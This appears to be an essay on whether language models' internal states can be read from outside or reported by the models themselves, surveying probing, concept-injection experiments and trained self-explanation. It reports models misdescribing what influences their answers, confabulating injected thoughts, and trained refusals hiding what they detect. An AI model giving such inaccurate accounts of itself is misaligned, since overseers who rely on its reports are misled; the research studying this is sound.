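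Current methods are far from being able to read a neural network's meanings from outside. Most probes test for propositions that researchers have chosen in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress by training separate probes for names and countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. With these, they could work out that a model represented Greg as living in Italy, even though they had no probe for that specific sentence. According to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, sparse autoencoders have found over 34 million features in one model, but Chalmers thinks such features rarely amount to whole propositions. Causal tracing and probing have mostly been used to study states like belief, and reveal little about goals.

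A thought log needs a theory of content as well as better tools. Chalmers compares the task to Lewis's problem of working out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts, except that the starting facts are about a network's weights, activations, history and surroundings. This assumes that those facts determine what the network believes and wants, at least for some systems and attitudes. Chalmers thinks partial theories are likely, and that work on AI may help improve them.

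Chalmers groups existing theories around two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. According to the use principle, a state represents what it leads the system to deal with. Probes rely on the information principle, and causal tracing relies on the use principle. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is sufficient alone. Correlation works fairly well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

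He lets a log contain "generalized" attitudes so that he does not have to argue about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat can have these attitudes, since it registers one temperature and aims at another. This makes a log easier to justify, much as his notion of quasi-belief does, but we could not tell from an entry whether its meaning was available to the system.

The log would also have to specify what each state is about. Suppose a state makes a model more likely to write "melted" after a sentence about ice in a hot oven. The log could record it as a judgement that the ice has melted or as a judgement that "melted" is probably the next word. In ordinary text the two judgements occur together, so a probe may not distinguish them, and strengthening the state would make the model write "melted" in either case. Researchers could test passages where the likely next word doesn't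 match what happened, such as a story whose narrator lies about the ice. If the state tracked whether the ice had melted rather than what the narrator said, and the model used it to answer questions about what really happened, the interpretation that it is a judgement about the ice would be better supported.

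## What language models can report about their own states

If researchers cannot tell from a language model's activations whether a state is about melting ice or about the next word, they could ask the model. Its answer might give them the introspective standpoint they lack when studying it from outside. People's reports about themselves are fallible too, but doctors and psychologists still learn a great deal from them.

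A language model would probably talk fluently about an inner life whether or not it had access to one. Its training text includes many diaries, novels and interviews in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, writes that such examples give models "a playbook" for acting as if they introspected. Even a true answer may not be evidence of introspection. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, because its developers trained it to give that answer.

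Models also often misdescribe what influences them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, and asked whether the hint would change its answer. The hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them.

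### What would count as introspection

On a simple definition, a machine introspects when the state it describes causes its report. This excludes the memorised statement about transformers, but it is still too broad. For example, a model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words. A high temperature tends to produce odd sentences, so a model can guess from its own odd sentence that its temperature was high. The temperature did cause the report, but anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

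*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than other models given the same prompt and generated sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models often reported a high temperature even when the real one was low.

Many researchers therefore also require privileged access, meaning that a system knows its own states better than an equally informed outsider does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually notice without working out when they last ate.

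Lindsey sets out four criteria for a model's report on its own state. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The fourth, which is harder to test, is that the model must internally represent the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", before or while it produces its answer. Suppose researchers stimulate activations that make a model likely to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. Without any such representation, it may still answer "I am thinking about love" because "love" is now the most likely word to finish the sentence. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not directly show that the model has this representation.

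### Do models know their own grammar?

To check a self-report, researchers need some other way to measure the state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, chose grammar because a language model gives every sentence a probability. Its preference between two sentences is

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

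If a model gives "The cats annoy Tim" eight times the probability of "The cats annoys Tim", its direct preference is log 8, or about 2.1. Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If models have privileged access, each model's answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's.

However, two models with similar training will agree about many sentences. So even without introspection, a model could predict itself better than it predicts a very different model. The study's 21 openly available models included some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from, which allowed a much stricter comparison.

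On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 and was no higher than we would expect from the similarity between models. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences that had no right answer.

The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. They seem to have used some knowledge of grammar without drawing on the probabilities that guide their own writing. A person can likewise call a construction ungrammatical even though she uses it every day. Song and colleagues allow that larger, closed models might do better.

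Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar weakness in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team calculated labels from a model's activations as it processed short descriptions of people's actions, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels of new descriptions. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did, so the model's success need not have reflected knowledge of its own activations. When Singh and colleagues removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model did little better than if it had always given the most common label.

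Other results give more support to the idea that models can report on themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. They had no such advantage in predicting when they would give in to a user's opinion, and Song and colleagues object that the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, although the ability did not transfer easily between models or tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed, which seems fair.

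### Injected thoughts

Lindsey's main experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, creates the state that the model has to report. It works like this:

1. Lindsey records a Claude model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about dust". He subtracts its average activations for other words, which leaves a vector v for "dust".
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
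3. As the model processes the question and answers it, he adds the vector to its activations at one layer: h_new = h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
4. He compares the answers with those from trials without an injection.

When a thought was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported it and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before naming it, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own answer. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the model's answers, and the model sometimes reported seeing dust.

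He also tested whether the vectors made the model answer yes to any question. He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, and the model did not say yes more often than usual. In another experiment, he injected an unrelated word's vector while models processed a sentence. They could often name the word and still copy the sentence correctly, so they did not seem to treat the injection as extra text.

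These controls rule out the simplest explanations, but the ability is unreliable even under the best conditions. Lindsey can also verify only whether the model detected a thought and named it correctly. When Opus 4.1 added that a thought felt like a sudden awareness of constellations, it may have been drawing on how people describe their thoughts in writing.

### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Detection depended heavily on the layer. The table gives the result for each measure at its best layer, as a share of coherent answers.

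| Model | Reported an injected thought | Named it correctly | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

There were few trials without an injection. A model that gave false alarms 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of giving none in 30.

Of the 4,733 times Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times, which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If a model had partly recognised the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "river" for "oceans".

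Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and the timing of Qwen's guesses also supports this. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen reported a thought almost as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. If the injection continues, it eventually leads the model to produce the right word.

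The models may not always be reporting on themselves. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injected thought, and at many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than that, so the researchers think it does detect some of them.

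Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect interventions on their activations or just anything odd. Lindsey's design cannot separate these, because the only odd trials are the ones with interventions. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often classed these trials as interventions too. The models still could not reliably tell the two apart when the researchers offered manipulation of the text as a separate answer.

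This is good evidence that these models do not detect injections as such, but weaker evidence that they detect nothing about their own states, since a prompt about an obsession presumably also puts a model into an unusual state. A woman can know that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the cause is her medicine or the heat. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

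Their more basic objection is that one state can vary with another without being about it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable, and the alteration would cause the message, but they deny that the rule would monitor the state as such. Millikan might reply that the rule does represent the alteration if that is its function. Even so, an alarm can have that function, and nobody thinks it understands its message.

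A model's denials are also hard to interpret. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a team that suppressed the activation patterns behind a model's refusals. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half of all trials include an injection, a denial lowered the probability of one from 50% to only 47% before the change, and to 28% afterwards. The model's training in how to answer had apparently kept it from reporting much of what it could detect.

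### Training models to explain themselves

If models do not reliably describe their own workings, researchers can try to train them to do so. Belinda Li, who led the study with the hints, wants people to be able to ask a model about itself without using specialised tools. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay from MIT, calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and how it works or behaves. This has three parts:

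- **Self-consistency.** The explanations are accurate. For example, a medical model that adopts whatever diagnosis the user suggests should report that it does so.
- **Causality.** If developers train the model to ignore such suggestions, its explanation should change too, and training a new explanation should change its behaviour.
- **Privileged access.** The model explains itself better than another model with the same resources and access to its inputs and outputs.

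Li and colleagues first used interpretability tools to find the correct explanations, then trained models to produce them. In one task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. They also trained models on the task with the hints. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

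| Task | Qwen, after training | Llama-3.1-8B, after training | Qwen, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predict the effect of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training clearly helped, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain it. But a third task suggests that other models can share this advantage. When the researchers trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which is not a significant difference. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. The models whose activations most resembled the target's generally did best.

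This resembles Nagel's idea that one creature can take up another's point of view if the two are similar enough, more than it resembles a private view of one's own states. The training also changes the model that gives the explanations but not the model it explains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

The requirement that causes run in both directions also needs care when developers train a model to behave as its explanation says, since the explanation and the behaviour may then agree because the behaviour has changed to fit. The training could make the model more predictable, but it would not show that the model had detected anything about itself.

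### Words that a model is ready to produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues start with the states that a model can put into words and ask what else those states do. They find them with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones:

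J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers a thousand texts. Applying J to a pattern of activations gives a list of words that the pattern tends to make the model produce, now or later. A representation is verbalizable if it tends to make the model produce a word across many contexts, even if the model doesn't produce that word in a given case.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

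Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain's control of posture, which we can't observe from within, with a deliberate plan to go shopping, which we can describe and use in reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the representations a language model can put into words, the model still wrote fluently and processed its input, but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. They compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when many different processes can use it.

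This result is more relevant to understanding than the injection experiments, because it concerns what states do besides producing reports. A state that a model can both report and use in reasoning comes closer to having a meaning that is available to the model and guides what it does. The lens is approximate, though, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with Lindsey while Anthropic was revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. The paper therefore received outside criticism before publication, but this was not an independent replication. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on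 this.

### Who labels the thought

Lindsey calls a vector "dust" because he obtained it from a question about dust, and he counts the model's answer as correct if it names dust. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which another language model is given the injected word and checks whether the answer is about that word or a closely related concept. So in both tests, the experimenter has interpreted the state before the model reports on it.

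In some of Lindsey's trials, the injected vectors had no such interpretation. When he injected random vectors at high strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 out of 100 trials. He also injected the negatives of concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, and the model claimed to notice things like a mirror, water and Pennsylvania. Lindsey suspects that it made these up, but he had no labels to check them against. The same problem would arise if a model had a concept that people lack. Even if the model described it as well as English allows, a grader would have nothing to compare the description with.

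The verbalizable representations depend less on the experimenter's choice, because the lens covers every word in the model's vocabulary. But the lens shows only which words a state tends to produce, so when we read "halfway" on the list, we rely on our own understanding of the word.

If the model's reports agree with the experimenter's labels, this can show that a pattern of activations reliably causes the model to use a particular word. Engineers could then ask a model about its states instead of examining its activations each time, but they would have to test whether this holds in the conditions where they meant to rely on it.

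Such agreement does not show that the word means to the model what it means to us. Suppose "dust" means snow to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary people, whose language only looks like English. Their model would be identical to ours, so their researchers would label the same vector "dust" and get the same answer equally often. Both teams would mark the report correct, but ours would take it to be about dust and theirs would take it to be about snow.

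An externalist could say that each model's word means what it means in the community that wrote its training text. That may be right, but the models' activations are identical, so the models could not discover the difference in meaning by examining them. Burge argues that a person who attributes a present thought to herself by thinking it cannot be wrong about which thought it is, but we can't simply assume the same of models. When researchers inject "oceans" and a model answers "apple", it seems to have produced a new word instead of repeating the thought it was supposed to report.

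Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Suppose that a state in the model normally occurs when a text concerns dust, and that it leads the model to suggest opening a window, to warn someone with an allergy and to answer "dust" when someone asks what it is thinking about. Functionalists can reply that once we know all these connections, there is no further question of whether "dust" means dust to the model. We treat children in much the same way, since their reports about themselves also begin with labels from other people. Parents teach a child to say that she is hungry by using the word when she cries before a meal.

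The reply is right that we shouldn't demand evidence about models that we could never have about people. But the reply requires much more than a correct answer in an injection test. Naming a concept is a small part of the role that a thought about dust plays in a person's life, and Qwen usually failed even to name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues test more of the role, but a state's effects on other states and on the model's words might not settle whether that state is about the world or only about text.

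If functionalists are right, an outsider who knew a state's whole causal role would already know anything the model could truthfully report about its meaning. The report would save her work, but it would not give her a second perspective. If functionalists are wrong, and "dust" means something to the model beyond the state's causal role, asking the model would not help her find out, because a model trained on human text could give the same answer in either case.
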